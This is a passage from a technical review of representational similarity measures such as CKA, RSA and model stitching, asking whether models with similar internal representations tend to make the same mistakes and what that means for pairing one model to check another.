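Two representations can also have the same neighbours but need different readouts. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, trained small language models on pairs of artificial languages with the same abstract grammar but different words and low-level rules. In the middle layers, a sentence and its translation had similar neighbours, even when a separate model had learned each language. The similarity was weaker near the input and output. A readout trained on one language can work on the other only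 if the information they share is also encoded along the same directions. Within a single model, the directions matched when the training data contained enough sentences that mixed the languages. Metrics that ignore rotation cannot detect whether the directions match.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) tests convergence in models that predict how a visual scene will change. It reports that a simple mapping could connect parts of different models while preserving their planning performance. This worked for several pairs of good models, although differences in architecture limited the convergence. The test is closer to behaviour than a similarity score because it shows that one model can use another's representation, but two models that both plan well can still fail in different situations.

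### What convergence would imply for errors

Convergence alone does not show whether models are right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) draws on a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse in poor light produces the same internal state as a dog, a correlation between the state and its causes cannot show whether the state represents only dogs or also badly lit horses. Similarity scores have the same limitation, because two models' neighbours match equally well whether both models place the horse among dogs and are likely to be wrong together, or both place it among horses and are likely to be right.

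A rising average is also weak evidence about a particular pair of models, or about the few inputs on which they fail. Suppose two models share 90% of their neighbours on the easiest 95% of inputs but only 10% on the hardest 5%, where they make all their mistakes. Their average overlap is 0.86, compared with 0.90 if they also shared 90% on the hard inputs. An operator could easily overlook that difference, although it comes entirely from the only inputs on which the models might fail together.

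Similarity can change sharply on unfamiliar inputs. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On materials like those in their training data, the more accurate models had more similar representations. On very different molecules, where the example model they examined made larger errors, nearly all the models produced similar representations that held little information. The models were more alike on these molecules than on familiar materials according to global metrics, but less alike according to a local metric. If the global metrics are the better guide, average similarity over familiar inputs would understate the risk of shared failure. Edamadaka and colleagues did not test whether the models' errors coincided.

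Shared neighbours might matter more for errors than shared distances do, because confusing an input with its near neighbours is one way to get it wrong. Suppose two models each label a picture by copying the label of the nearest picture in the same labelled collection. Whenever both find the same nearest picture, they give the same answer, right or wrong. If this happens for 95% of pictures and each model is wrong on 10%, the models can disagree on at most 5% of pictures. Each can then be wrong alone on at most 2.5%, so both must be wrong on at least 7.5%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. If they find the same nearest picture for 80% of pictures or fewer, they might never be wrong on the same picture.

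Real models have learned readouts and do not copy labels in this way, so it remains a hypothesis that shared neighbours lead to shared errors. Researchers do not seem to have tested neighbour overlap directly against joint failures. The closest evidence comes from *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023), which counted the internal features shared by pairs of image classifiers. When the two classifiers had different architectures, pairs that shared many features also tended to share many errors. Error overlap varied widely among pairs with a moderate number of shared features. Pairs with very few tended to share fewer errors, although according to the paper a low count does not guarantee this. Networks with the same architecture did not show the pattern. High similarity may therefore be stronger evidence that two models will fail together than low similarity is that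 they will fail independently. The label-copying example has the same asymmetry, because two models can find different nearest pictures that carry the same wrong label.

Gorbett and colleagues give a rough idea of how much errors overlap in language models when the readouts are of the same kind. The error correlation between two of their linear probes averaged 36% to 48% of the maximum that the probes' error rates allowed, depending on the type of probe. By disagreeing, the less accurate probe in a pair exposed only about 40% of the better probe's mistakes.

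## Whether the scores track differences in model outputs

Two models can have dissimilar representations and identical outputs, or similar representations and different outputs, but these cases may be rare among trained models. Several groups have scored many pairs of models and tested whether the pairs with less similar representations also behave less alike. The scores usually track behaviour to some extent, but none of these groups measured shared failure separately from other behaviour.

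### Differences in accuracy

Ding and colleagues built the first systematic test of this kind in 2021. It has four steps:

1. Collect representations that differ in some way, such as the random seed or the layer they come from.
2. Measure how well each one supports a task, and take the best as the reference.
3. For every other representation, compute its distance from the reference and the gap in performance between the two.
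4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the gaps.

A metric does well if the representations it places furthest from the reference also perform worst. The table gives the rank correlations for five of the six tests on BERT models. PWCCA is a form of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations:

| What varied | Measure of performance | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
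|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Linear probe, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and number of directions removed | Linear probe, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on sentences with shared words | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

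Procrustes distance had the best average over all six tests, at 0.58, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. It came first in only one test but was never far behind in the others. CKA did worst when the researchers removed low-variance directions, and PWCCA did worst across layers, as their simpler checks had suggested. On small image networks, Procrustes distance and CKA were nearly tied, at 0.30 and 0.31.

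The third row of the table is the most relevant to shared failure. It uses McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT, which were about equally accurate on ordinary sentences but differed in accuracy on sentences designed to mislead them. Ding and colleagues computed the distances on ordinary sentences only, and these partly predicted which copies would do badly on the misleading ones. Activations on ordinary inputs can therefore help predict failures that accuracy on those inputs does not. But the prediction is weak, since a correlation of 0.57 leaves about two-thirds of the variation in the rankings unexplained, and the correlation nearly vanished in the last two rows.

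The gap in accuracy between two copies is also a poor predictor of joint failure. Suppose the reference copy is wrong on 40% of the misleading sentences. A copy that is wrong on all of them has the largest possible gap, yet it fails on every sentence the reference misses. Another copy that is wrong on 40% has no gap, but its errors might not overlap with the reference's at all. A metric with a perfect score on this test would therefore rate the first copy, the worst possible checker, as the most different from the reference.

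### Differences in individual outputs

ReSi, the benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues, also compares outputs one input at a time. They trained ten models that differed only in random seed on each dataset, giving 45 pairs per dataset. They measured the difference between two models' outputs by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when both models give the same probability to every label and grows as the probabilities differ more. They correlated each pair's average divergence with its similarity score.

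The paper's example results come from a network that labels the nodes of a graph, a BERT model that judges film reviews, and a ResNet-18 that sorts pictures into 100 classes. A positive number means that pairs with more similar representations had more similar outputs:

| Metric | Graphs | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| RSA | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
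| Procrustes, representations scaled to equal size | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Procrustes, representations not scaled | −0.18 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard variant) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. For CKA, that share is 34% on graphs, 23% on language and 9% on vision. The two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in whether the researcher first scales the representations to the same overall size, but on graphs, scaling changes the correlation from −0.18 to 0.63.

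No measure did best everywhere. Averaged over ReSi's six tests, CKA ranked first of the 24 measures for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, have since improved on ReSi's best correlations with outputs for language and vision. Some of their measures combine several layers of each network before comparing the networks, so the result does not depend on one chosen layer.

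A metric can track one kind of difference in behaviour but not another, even for the same models. On the film reviews, CKA had a correlation of 0.48 with differences in outputs but −0.06 with differences in accuracy. It would be risky to infer from the first correlation that CKA also tracks shared errors.

The ten models in each set were also nearly alike, which may make the correlations misleadingly low. When all the pairs are about equally similar, small random variations can change their ranking. A set with different architectures and training data would have a wider range of scores and outputs. But its models would also differ in layer width and variance, which can change a score without changing any output. ReSi's correlations could therefore be either too low or too high for the pairs an operator would consider.

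Another ReSi test is closer to the operator's problem. Klabunde and colleagues added an artificial cue to the training data that gave away the correct label always, sometimes or no more often than chance. They tested whether each metric rated models trained with equally reliable cues as more alike than models whose cues differed in reliability. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CKA scored 1.00 for graphs and vision but only 0.38 for language, where the best measures, all based on neighbours, reached 0.64. Models that rely on different cues should fail on different inputs, so the perfect scores are encouraging. However, these models were deliberately trained to differ in a way that ordinary pairs of models may not.

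### More varied models

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, tested a broader group of 19 vision models on 20 sets of images. They trained a new linear readout on each model's activations and compared the readouts' outputs in several ways, including error consistency. After averaging these measures of behaviour, they correlated the result with each metric across pairs of models:

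| Metric | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity (how well a linear map from one model's activations predicts the other's) | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

These correlations are much higher than ReSi's for vision, but the group included untrained networks. An untrained network differs from a trained one in both its representations and its behaviour, so any metric that separates the two will correlate with behaviour. Procrustes distance separated them far better than CCA or linear predictivity did.

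Including untrained networks can produce a high correlation between representational and behavioural similarity even when the score cannot distinguish among trained ones. In an invented example, 15 trained and 4 untrained networks form 171 pairs, 105 of them between trained networks. These 105 pairs average three within-group standard deviations higher than the rest on both kinds of similarity, but the two are unrelated within each group of pairs. The correlation over all 171 pairs is 0.68, yet the score gives an operator, who would choose only among trained networks, no information about which of them behave alike.

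*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) reports a similar effect when comparing metrics. RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked 27 representations in much the same order, but their rankings agreed markedly less without the control representations.

The new readouts probably raise Bo and colleagues' correlations too, because readouts trained the same way on the same labels tend to use the same parts of a representation. Potter and colleagues avoided both problems by observing how 23 trained language models interacted in games and writing tasks. Pairs with higher CKA cooperated better and wrote less original text. But the link was strongest in the early layers, which suggests that it reflects shared vocabulary more than shared judgement.

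### Behaviour computed from the representation

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) reports a high correlation between CKA and how often two vision models agree about which of three pictures is the odd one out. The researchers computed each choice from the model's representations, not from an answer the model produced. They found the two pictures whose representations had the highest cosine similarity and counted the third as the model's choice.

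Much of the correlation is built in, because CKA compares two models' tables of similarities between inputs, and the odd-one-out choices come from nearly the same tables. Two models with the same cosine similarities always make the same choices, regardless of their readouts. Given a husky, a wolf and a teapot, both would pick the teapot as the odd one out, even if one readout labels the husky correctly and the other labels it a wolf.

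Fitting a flexible readout to each model weakens the link between choices and representations, so models with different representations can make choices that are hard to tell apart. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted a linear transformation to each of 20 vision models so that its choices matched millions of human choices. They then generated artificial choices from each fitted model, refitted all 20 models to those choices from scratch, and checked whether the model that had produced the choices predicted them best. Even with millions of choices, it did so less than 80% of the time (chance is 5%).

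### Model stitching

CKA counts every direction with enough variance, including those that later layers ignore. *Model stitching* tests whether one network's later layers can use the other's representation. The researcher takes the layers of network A up to some point, takes the layers of network B after a matching point, and trains a small linear layer T to connect them while keeping everything else fixed:

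$$\text{stitched output} = B_{\text{end}}\big(T(A_{\text{front}}(x))\big)$$

If the stitched network is as accurate as B, or gives the same outputs, then A's representation contains what B's later layers need. Stitching works in some cases where CKA is misleading. The representations (s, 3u) and (s, 3v), where only s matters for the task, have a CKA of about 0.01, but they stitch perfectly because the stitching map T can pass on s and the readout doesn't depend on the rest.

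Showing that two representations are equally useful for a task requires a working connection in each direction. Almudévar and Ortega point out that A's representation might contain everything B needs and more, in which case B's front layers could not replace A's.

Perfect stitching scores in both directions do not show that two models make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, models A and B share a representation, but their readouts use different coordinates, so they are never wrong together. Connecting A's front to B's readout reproduces B, and the reverse connection reproduces A. Both connections score perfectly because each stitched network leaves out the front model's own readout.

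Stitching can also succeed when two networks rely on different evidence. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained one network on CIFAR-10 photographs and another on copies with an added pixel whose colour revealed the class. The second network did barely better than chance on photographs without the pixel. When they connected its deep layers to the end of the first network, using images with the pixel, the stitched network still agreed closely with the first. By that depth both networks have probably separated the classes, so the connecting layer only has to match each class in one network to the same class in the other.

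Athanasiadis and colleagues' remedy was to replace each training image with one made from noise to match the original in the front network, similar to Feather and colleagues' model metamers. They trained the connecting layer on these images, using the end network's responses to them as targets. If the end network responds differently to the noise-based image and the original, the connecting layer learns a mapping that fails on ordinary images. Under this test, agreement between the pixel-based network and the ordinary one quickly fell to chance. The method has so far been tried only on image classifiers, and it also leaves out the front network's readout.

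### Decision variable correlation

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, keep only the direction that best separates two classes. To compare two networks on cats and dogs, they first reduce each representation to its 25 main directions. They then find the axis w that best separates cats from dogs in each network and record where every image falls along it. For the images of one class, the score is

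$$\text{DVC} = \text{corr}\left(w_A^\top x_A,\; w_B^\top x_B\right)$$

where x_A and x_B are the two networks' reduced representations of an image. The score is high if the cats that look most like dogs to one network also look most like dogs to the other. Computing it within a class matters, because any two accurate networks would agree that cats as a group differ from dogs. Qian and colleagues average the results over all classes and pairs of classes. They also correct for noise by splitting each network's units into halves and measuring how well the halves agree.

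This is much closer to shared error than CKA is, because both networks would misclassify an image that falls far enough on the wrong side of both axes. Among networks trained on ImageNet, the score correlated strongly with error consistency when Qian and colleagues gave every network the same kind of fitted readout. Nine networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images had an average correlation of 0.69 with one another on this score, despite their different architectures. An operator who paired two of them because their designs differ might gain little diversity.

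The DVC ignores bias towards one answer, which can raise error consistency, and Qian and colleagues present this as an advantage. For an operator, however, a shared bias is a source of joint failure. Suppose two networks' positions along their axes are unrelated within each class, so that their DVC is zero, and each network is wrong on 10% of cats and 10% of dogs. Both are then wrong on 1% of images. If both thresholds shift to favour "cat", so that each network is wrong on 1% of cats and 39% of dogs, then with equal numbers of cats and dogs both are wrong on 7.6% of images, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Error consistency (κ) rises from 0 to 0.23, but the DVC is still zero because the images have not moved along either axis.

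Finding the axes also requires labels. Anyone with labels for the relevant inputs could count the models' joint failures directly, although the score may give a steadier estimate when those failures are rare.

### From output differences to joint failures

A difference between two models' outputs is not the opposite of a shared error. The two are closely related only when a question has two possible answers. Two models then disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, so if D is the share of inputs on which they disagree,

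$$\text{joint failure rate} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 - D}{2}$$

For models that err on 10% and 5% of inputs, a disagreement rate of 14% means that both fail on 0.5%, and a rate of 10% means that both fail on 2.5%. Disagreement is useful here only alongside the two error rates, because two models that never disagree could both be perfect or both be wrong half the time.

When there are more than two possible answers, two models can disagree even when both are wrong. If each is wrong on 20% of pictures and they disagree on 20%, both could be wrong on between 10% and 20%. The divergence that ReSi uses is an even less direct measure of joint failure, because it also counts differences in confidence. If one model gives the correct label a probability of 99% and the other gives it 60%, their outputs differ considerably although both are right.

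The two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in Wald and colleagues' experiment were both wrong on about 3% of images, so the other 97% would largely determine the average difference between their outputs. A metric could track that average well and still give no information about the images both networks got wrong.

None of these tests isolates the inputs on which both models are wrong. Bo and colleagues come closest by including error consistency, but that measure also counts inputs that both models get right, and their main correlations average it with other measures of behaviour. A direct test would compute each pair's joint failure rate, subtract the rate expected from the two models' accuracies, and correlate the excess with the similarity score. For image models, the closest to this is Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' comparison of CKA with error consistency, which covered only six pairs.

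## Whether language models with similar insides make the same mistakes

Most tests comparing similarity scores with model behaviour used image classifiers or small language models. Three studies from 2026 each examined the activations of 15 to 23 language models, including some with 70 billion parameters or more. One of them, Usama and Chang's *Convergence Without Understanding*, reports a similarity score for the problems that two models both get wrong.

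### Similarity on the problems that models fail

Usama and Chang gave 16 models 800 problems, 200 each from tests of mathematics, science, common misconceptions and common sense. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the problem, before it began its answer. They sorted the problems by how many of the 14 smaller models solved them, and averaged linear CKA over the 91 pairs of those models.

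The models' internal representations were more alike on the problems that most of the models failed. CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. When Usama and Chang added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, the scores were almost the same (0.901 and 0.839).

They also split the problems separately for each pair. The last column here is an average calculated from their counts of how many models solved each problem:

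| Problems compared | CKA | Problems per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 0.897 | 242 |
| Only one right | 0.935 | 328 |
| Both wrong | 0.959 | 230 |

The table compares different problems for the same pairs, so its last row is not evidence that similar representations lead to shared failure, and it doesn't help an operator who has to choose between pairs. Suppose one pair scores 0.98 on its joint failures and 0.92 on its joint successes, and another scores 0.90 and 0.84. Both pairs score higher on their joint failures, as in the table, but either could fail together more often.

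However, CKA was higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906), and 83 of the 91 model pairs showed this pattern. If similar representations led to similar answers, we would expect the reverse.

Usama and Chang advise against choosing models for low CKA, and they had the data to test this advice. Their counts imply that an average pair of models failed together on 28.8% of the problems, compared with 24.1% if errors were independent, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.2. They do not report checking whether this excess was larger for pairs with higher CKA.

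### How the choice of problems affects the scores

These models have roughly 1,500 to 5,000 units per layer, far more than the number of problems in each group. If their variance were spread evenly, two unrelated layers of 3,000 units would score about 0.94 on 201 problems, higher than the 0.897 that Usama and Chang found. But with a participation ratio of 50, they would score only 0.20. Without knowing the participation ratio, we can't tell how much of the 0.897 reflects a real resemblance.

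The flaw is most obvious for the five problems that all 14 models solved, where CKA was 0.912. Two unrelated layers of 3,000 units with evenly spread variance would have a CKA above 0.99 on five inputs.

The appendix does not correct for this. It repeats the comparison with an RBF kernel, SVCCA, neighbour overlap and smaller random sets of problems, but not with debiased CKA or shuffled inputs. Usama and Chang argue that centring the activations reduces the bias, but CKA already includes centring, and the baseline remains. Their smaller sets shrink the hard and easy groups together, so they don't test the effect of one group being larger than the other. Usama and Chang also call CKA stable because its variance across these sets was below 0.008. If they mean statistical variance, that allows a standard deviation of almost 0.09, more than the 0.067 gap between hard and easy problems.

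Even so, the width bias probably doesn't explain the overall gap. The hard and easy groups are nearly the same size, and if their participation ratios are equal, the difference in size can change the baseline by at most 0.027. Neighbour overlap, whose baseline does not depend on width, was also higher on hard problems (0.645 against 0.584). In a smaller test of four models without instruction tuning, the hard group was larger, which should have lowered its baseline, but it still scored 0.962, compared with 0.827 for the easy group.

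The mix of subjects is a more serious concern. Every model can tell a mathematics problem from an everyday sentence that needs an ending, so a group split evenly between the two will produce a high CKA. In an invented example, two models separate two subjects in the same way, with the subjects' centres one unit apart. Within each subject, each model has a total variance of 1, spread evenly over 100 directions that are unrelated to the other model's. With enough problems to make the width bias negligible, changing the mix from half of each subject to 90% of one lowers CKA from 0.86 to 0.45, even though neither model has changed how it represents any problem.

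We can remove the effect of the mix by looking at each subject separately:

| Subject | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Common misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Common sense | +0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |

The average of these four differences is 0.02, less than a third of the overall gap, so much of that gap may come from the mix of subjects. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics is different because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so successful models have to work alike. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

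Unequal group sizes could also explain the reversal. Each subject has only 200 problems, and Usama and Chang don't report how many were hard or easy. Suppose 30 science problems were hard and 110 were easy. With a participation ratio of 50, models with nothing in common would have a baseline CKA of 0.63 on the hard problems and 0.31 on the easy ones, so they would appear more alike on the hard problems. If mathematics had many hard problems and few easy ones, the same bias would produce the opposite result. Using debiased CKA on equal numbers of hard and easy problems within each subject would show whether either difference is real.

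Usama and Chang propose that hard problems make models spread their attention over more of the text, which blurs the differences between them. In the six models they checked, attention was more spread out on problems that fewer models solved, with absolute correlations of 0.41 to 0.48. But attention can also spread further on longer problems, and Usama and Chang do not report controlling for length.

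### Earlier layers, later layers and untrained models

The layers at which two models are compared may matter more than the problems used to compare them. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They interpret this to mean that the models encode problems in similar ways but compute answers differently.

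If they are right, a score averaged over all layers would mostly reflect processing that has little to do with which answer a model gives. But they also report a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for the layers after the dividing point. The two figures may cover different layers, or a few layers near the output may lower the second. Either way, a score of 0.274 would not show that the models' errors are independent.

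All these activations also precede the model's answer. If a model makes a mistake in the third step of solving a mathematics problem, comparing activations from the end of the question would leave out the ones that produced the mistake.

Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612 on all 800 problems. Usama and Chang conclude that models start out similar because they share an architecture, and that training pushes them apart. The width bias may explain part of the difference. Two unrelated layers of 3,000 units would score 0.79 on 800 problems if their variance were evenly spread, but much less if training had concentrated it in a few directions. The bias can't explain all of the difference, because neighbour overlap was also higher in the untrained models (0.592 against 0.435). Untrained models have learned no facts or misconceptions, so a high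 similarity score doesn't require shared knowledge.

At the embedding layer, where a model looks up a list of numbers for each token, CKA was 0.000. Usama and Chang attribute this to the models' different vocabularies, but ordinary CKA is above zero even for unrelated representations. More likely, every problem ended with the same token, so each model's embedding was identical for all 800 problems and there was no variation to compare.

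Another experiment tested whether models share information about their own correctness. A probe trained on one model's activations to predict whether that model would be right was 66% accurate on other models, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common result. Removing the relevant directions from a model's activations changed 5.5% of its answers on problems that most models had solved. The directions that models share may therefore have little influence on their answers, although removing a few linear directions would miss information stored in another form.

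### Similar models in games

Potter and colleagues provide better-controlled evidence that CKA is related to behaviour, though not to errors. They had 23 models play four cooperation games and complete four writing tasks in pairs, with 276 pairings including each model with itself.

In one game, a model chooses a secret word and gives a one-word hint, and its partner guesses the word from the hint and the first letter. Falcon3-10B chose "moon" and gave the hint "night", but gpt-oss-20b guessed "midnight". When gpt-oss-20b played with itself, it chose "mystery", gave the hint "puzzle", and guessed correctly. The predicted number of correct guesses was about 66% higher for the most similar pairs than for the least similar pairs.

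Pairs of more similar models also earned more in a game where each player decides how much of $100 to put into a shared pot, but they wrote less varied text. In the haiku task, an increase in CKA from 0 to 1 would correspond to about 3.4 fewer distinct poems out of ten, with no clear change in quality.

Width bias is unlikely to explain these results, because the trends were the same with unbiased CKA and at least 817 comparison inputs. Potter and colleagues allowed for each model's general tendency to do well or badly. In further regressions, they controlled for differences in test performance and for whether two models were identical, came from the same family, used the same tokenizer or differed in size. CKA remained a significant predictor, stronger than family or size.

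In two of the money games, CKA still predicted earnings after the researchers controlled for how far apart the two players' choices were. It did not do so in a third game, where players try to guess two-thirds of the average of the numbers they choose, so an operator could have learned as much there by comparing the models' numbers.

Two models do well at the word game if they make the same associations, even ones nobody else would make. An operator would want to avoid this similarity when choosing one model to check another, because shared associations might also lead both to the same wrong answer to a factual question. However, the correct guess in the game is whatever the partner had in mind, so the results don't measure how often two models are wrong about the same fact.

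### The least similar pair

Of all 276 pairings, the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 had the lowest CKA, 0.11. An operator who chose the pair with the lowest score would therefore pick two models from the same developer and generation, although Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer tend to share more wrong answers.

Potter and colleagues do not explain the low score. They note that the Gemma models are generally less similar to other models, while models within a family are usually more alike. Poorly matched layers can't fully account for it, since comparing each layer with its best match raises the score only to 0.29.

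Extreme activations are one possible cause, since a few dominant directions can determine CKA. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports that activations reached 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

Suppose one direction accounts for 80% of the variance in each model, and 20 others account for 1% each. If the two models match perfectly on the 20 smaller directions but not at all on the large one, their CKA is about 0.003. Without the large direction, it would be 1. If both readouts ignore the large direction, the models could make exactly the same mistakes despite the low score.

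A simple check would be to remove the units with the largest activations and compute CKA again. *LastOPD* (2026), which studies how to train one model to imitate another's activations, does this for its own models by removing the top 1% of units. In each of the five models it examined, the most active unit was 32 to 83 times as active as the median one. But two models of the same lineage shared 93% of their most active units, so extreme activations could also make related models look more alike. Nobody appears to have run this check on the two Gemma models. Counting the mistakes they share would be even more useful, because it would show whether the least similar pair also makes unusually independent mistakes.

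### Shared errors in readouts from activations

Gorbett and colleagues measured shared errors directly in 15 models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They compared the errors of readouts, and their results show whether reading a model's activations instead of its answer makes its errors more independent of another model's. They did not compare similarity scores, so their results do not show whether models with a higher CKA fail together more often.

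For each model, they compared its yes-or-no answers about whether claims were true with the verdicts of linear probes on its final layer. The models said yes too readily, and pairs accepted 30.2% of false claims together. To make the comparison fair, Gorbett and colleagues raised each model's threshold until it accepted as many claims as its probe did. They then divided the joint acceptance of false claims into the amount expected from the error rates alone and the amount added by correlated errors:

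| Readout | Expected if independent | Added by correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, matched to first probe | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| First probe (mass-mean) | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Answers, matched to second probe | 10.5% | 4.0% | 14.5% |
| Second probe (logistic) | 4.6% | 4.2% | 8.8% |

Almost all of the improvement came from higher accuracy, since correlation added about as much to the joint failure rate as before. The gains varied greatly between datasets. The first type of probe cut the joint failure rate from 21.0% to 10.2% on questions about common misconceptions, but it did slightly worse than the models' answers on a set of questions about short passages.

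The table also shows that diversity could reduce joint failures only to a limited extent. If the first type of probe made completely independent errors with the same accuracy, the joint failure rate would fall from 9.1% to 5.4%. Choosing models from different families lowered it by less than one percentage point.

Gorbett and colleagues point out a flaw in the comparison between families. Two of the five families contributed only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average, which raised the error rates of mixed pairs. When only the other three families were compared, mixed pairs still had a lower error correlation than same-family pairs (0.30 versus 0.36), but the difference was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size. Joint failure rates for individual pairs on individual datasets ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing that two models come from different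 families does little to predict how often that pair will fail together.

The probes' errors were correlated even though each probe read a different model. Similar representations could explain this, but so could the training data, since probes that learn from the same labelled claims tend to make similar errors. When Gorbett and colleagues trained the two probes in each pair on separate halves of the data, the error correlation fell by 0.043 for the second type of probe and did not fall for the first. Some claims may also be difficult for any readout. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know whether the pairs with the most similar activations also had the most correlated errors.

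### The test that is still missing

No published study appears to have tested whether CKA or neighbour overlap predicts shared errors across many pairs of language models while controlling for accuracy and model family, though several come close.

*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) compared the same model across languages. It measured shared mistakes with κp on translated exam questions, and similarity by the cosine between activations for translated sentences. In two Qwen3 models, pairs of languages with more similar activations also tended to have more similar mistakes. The missing study would test for the same relationship between two models instead of between two languages in one model. The relationship may also reflect the amount of training text, since widely used languages probably score higher on both measures.

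| Study | What it compares between models | Measure of shared error | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Developer, architecture, size | Same wrong answer | Accuracy |
| Tieman and Markou | Compressed text outputs | Same wrong answer, corrected for chance | Accuracy, meaning of outputs |
| Mishra and colleagues | Activations in two languages, within one model | κp | None |
| Potter and colleagues | CKA | None | Performance, family, size, tokenizer |
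| Usama and Chang | CKA | Both wrong, but not related to CKA pair by pair | None |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Model family | Both accept a false claim | Accuracy, size |

Kim and colleagues' regression covers 60,726 pairs of models on one leaderboard. Across their three datasets, the included features explain between 34% and 62% of the variation in how often models give the same wrong answer. Similar representations might account for some of the rest. A researcher could test this by adding a representational similarity score to such a regression and checking whether predictions improve.

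The regression has to include accuracy because accuracy is related to both similarity and shared errors. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared the representations of 14 language models for 75 behaviours. It measured each pair's capability by how well the weaker model predicted text. Across the 91 pairs, the rank correlation between capability and similarity was 0.68 for RSA, 0.40 for neighbour overlap and −0.38 for CKA, although the CKA result was not clearly different from zero.

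Suppose capability has a correlation of 0.5 with shared errors, and similarity is related to shared errors only through capability. If the relationships are linear, RSA would still correlate with shared errors at 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.34, and CKA at −0.19. A researcher who ignored capability could conclude from RSA that similar models fail together, and from CKA that they fail more independently, even though neither score adds any information about shared errors beyond what capability provides.

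The choice of metric could also hide a real relationship between similar representations and shared mistakes. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 models using a version of RSA that can give more weight to sentences with similar representations. The average score was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences from web text, but 0.10 when they kept only the closest neighbours. Some of that drop is expected because correlations usually shrink when the distances cover a narrower range. But a score over all sentences mostly reflects broad differences of topic, while many mistakes involve confusing similar inputs.

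Wu and Khosla also gave one model the original sentences and the other model versions with slightly different meanings. Changing the scope of a logical word such as "not" or "all" lowered the score much more than changing who did what to whom. Ordinary RSA may therefore be a poor guide to errors about who did what to whom, like those that McCoy and colleagues found in BERT.

The study would also need many more models than most of these used. Tieman and Markou found a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.2 between their output-based score and shared wrong answers. With 91 independent pairs, the 95% margin of error on such a correlation would also be about 0.2. But 91 pairs come from only 14 models, and each model appears in 13 of them, so the pairs are not independent. Tieman and Markou, who had 38 models, calculated their margins by resampling whole models instead of pairs. Doing the same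 with CKA would require access to the activations of a similar number of models, which rules out most commercial ones.

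## What a similarity score could support in a claim of diversity

A developer who calls two models "diverse" may mean that they have separate origins, that they compute their answers differently, or that they fail independently. An operator who wants one model to catch the other's mistakes needs them to fail independently, but the other two claims are easier to support. A similarity score provides different evidence for each claim.

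### Separate origins

Some developers have presented a modified copy of another company's language model as their own. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes using CKA to expose such copies. The test gives both models 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions, and computes linear CKA between their last-token activations at the 18th layer.

With Llama-2-7B as the suspected parent, derived models averaged 0.997 and unrelated ones 0.22. The score stayed high even after heavy modification. Llemma, a mathematics model trained on another 700 billion tokens, scored 0.996, whereas two methods that compare weights gave 0.01 and 0.23. Versions pruned from 7 billion parameters to 1.3 billion scored at least 0.93.

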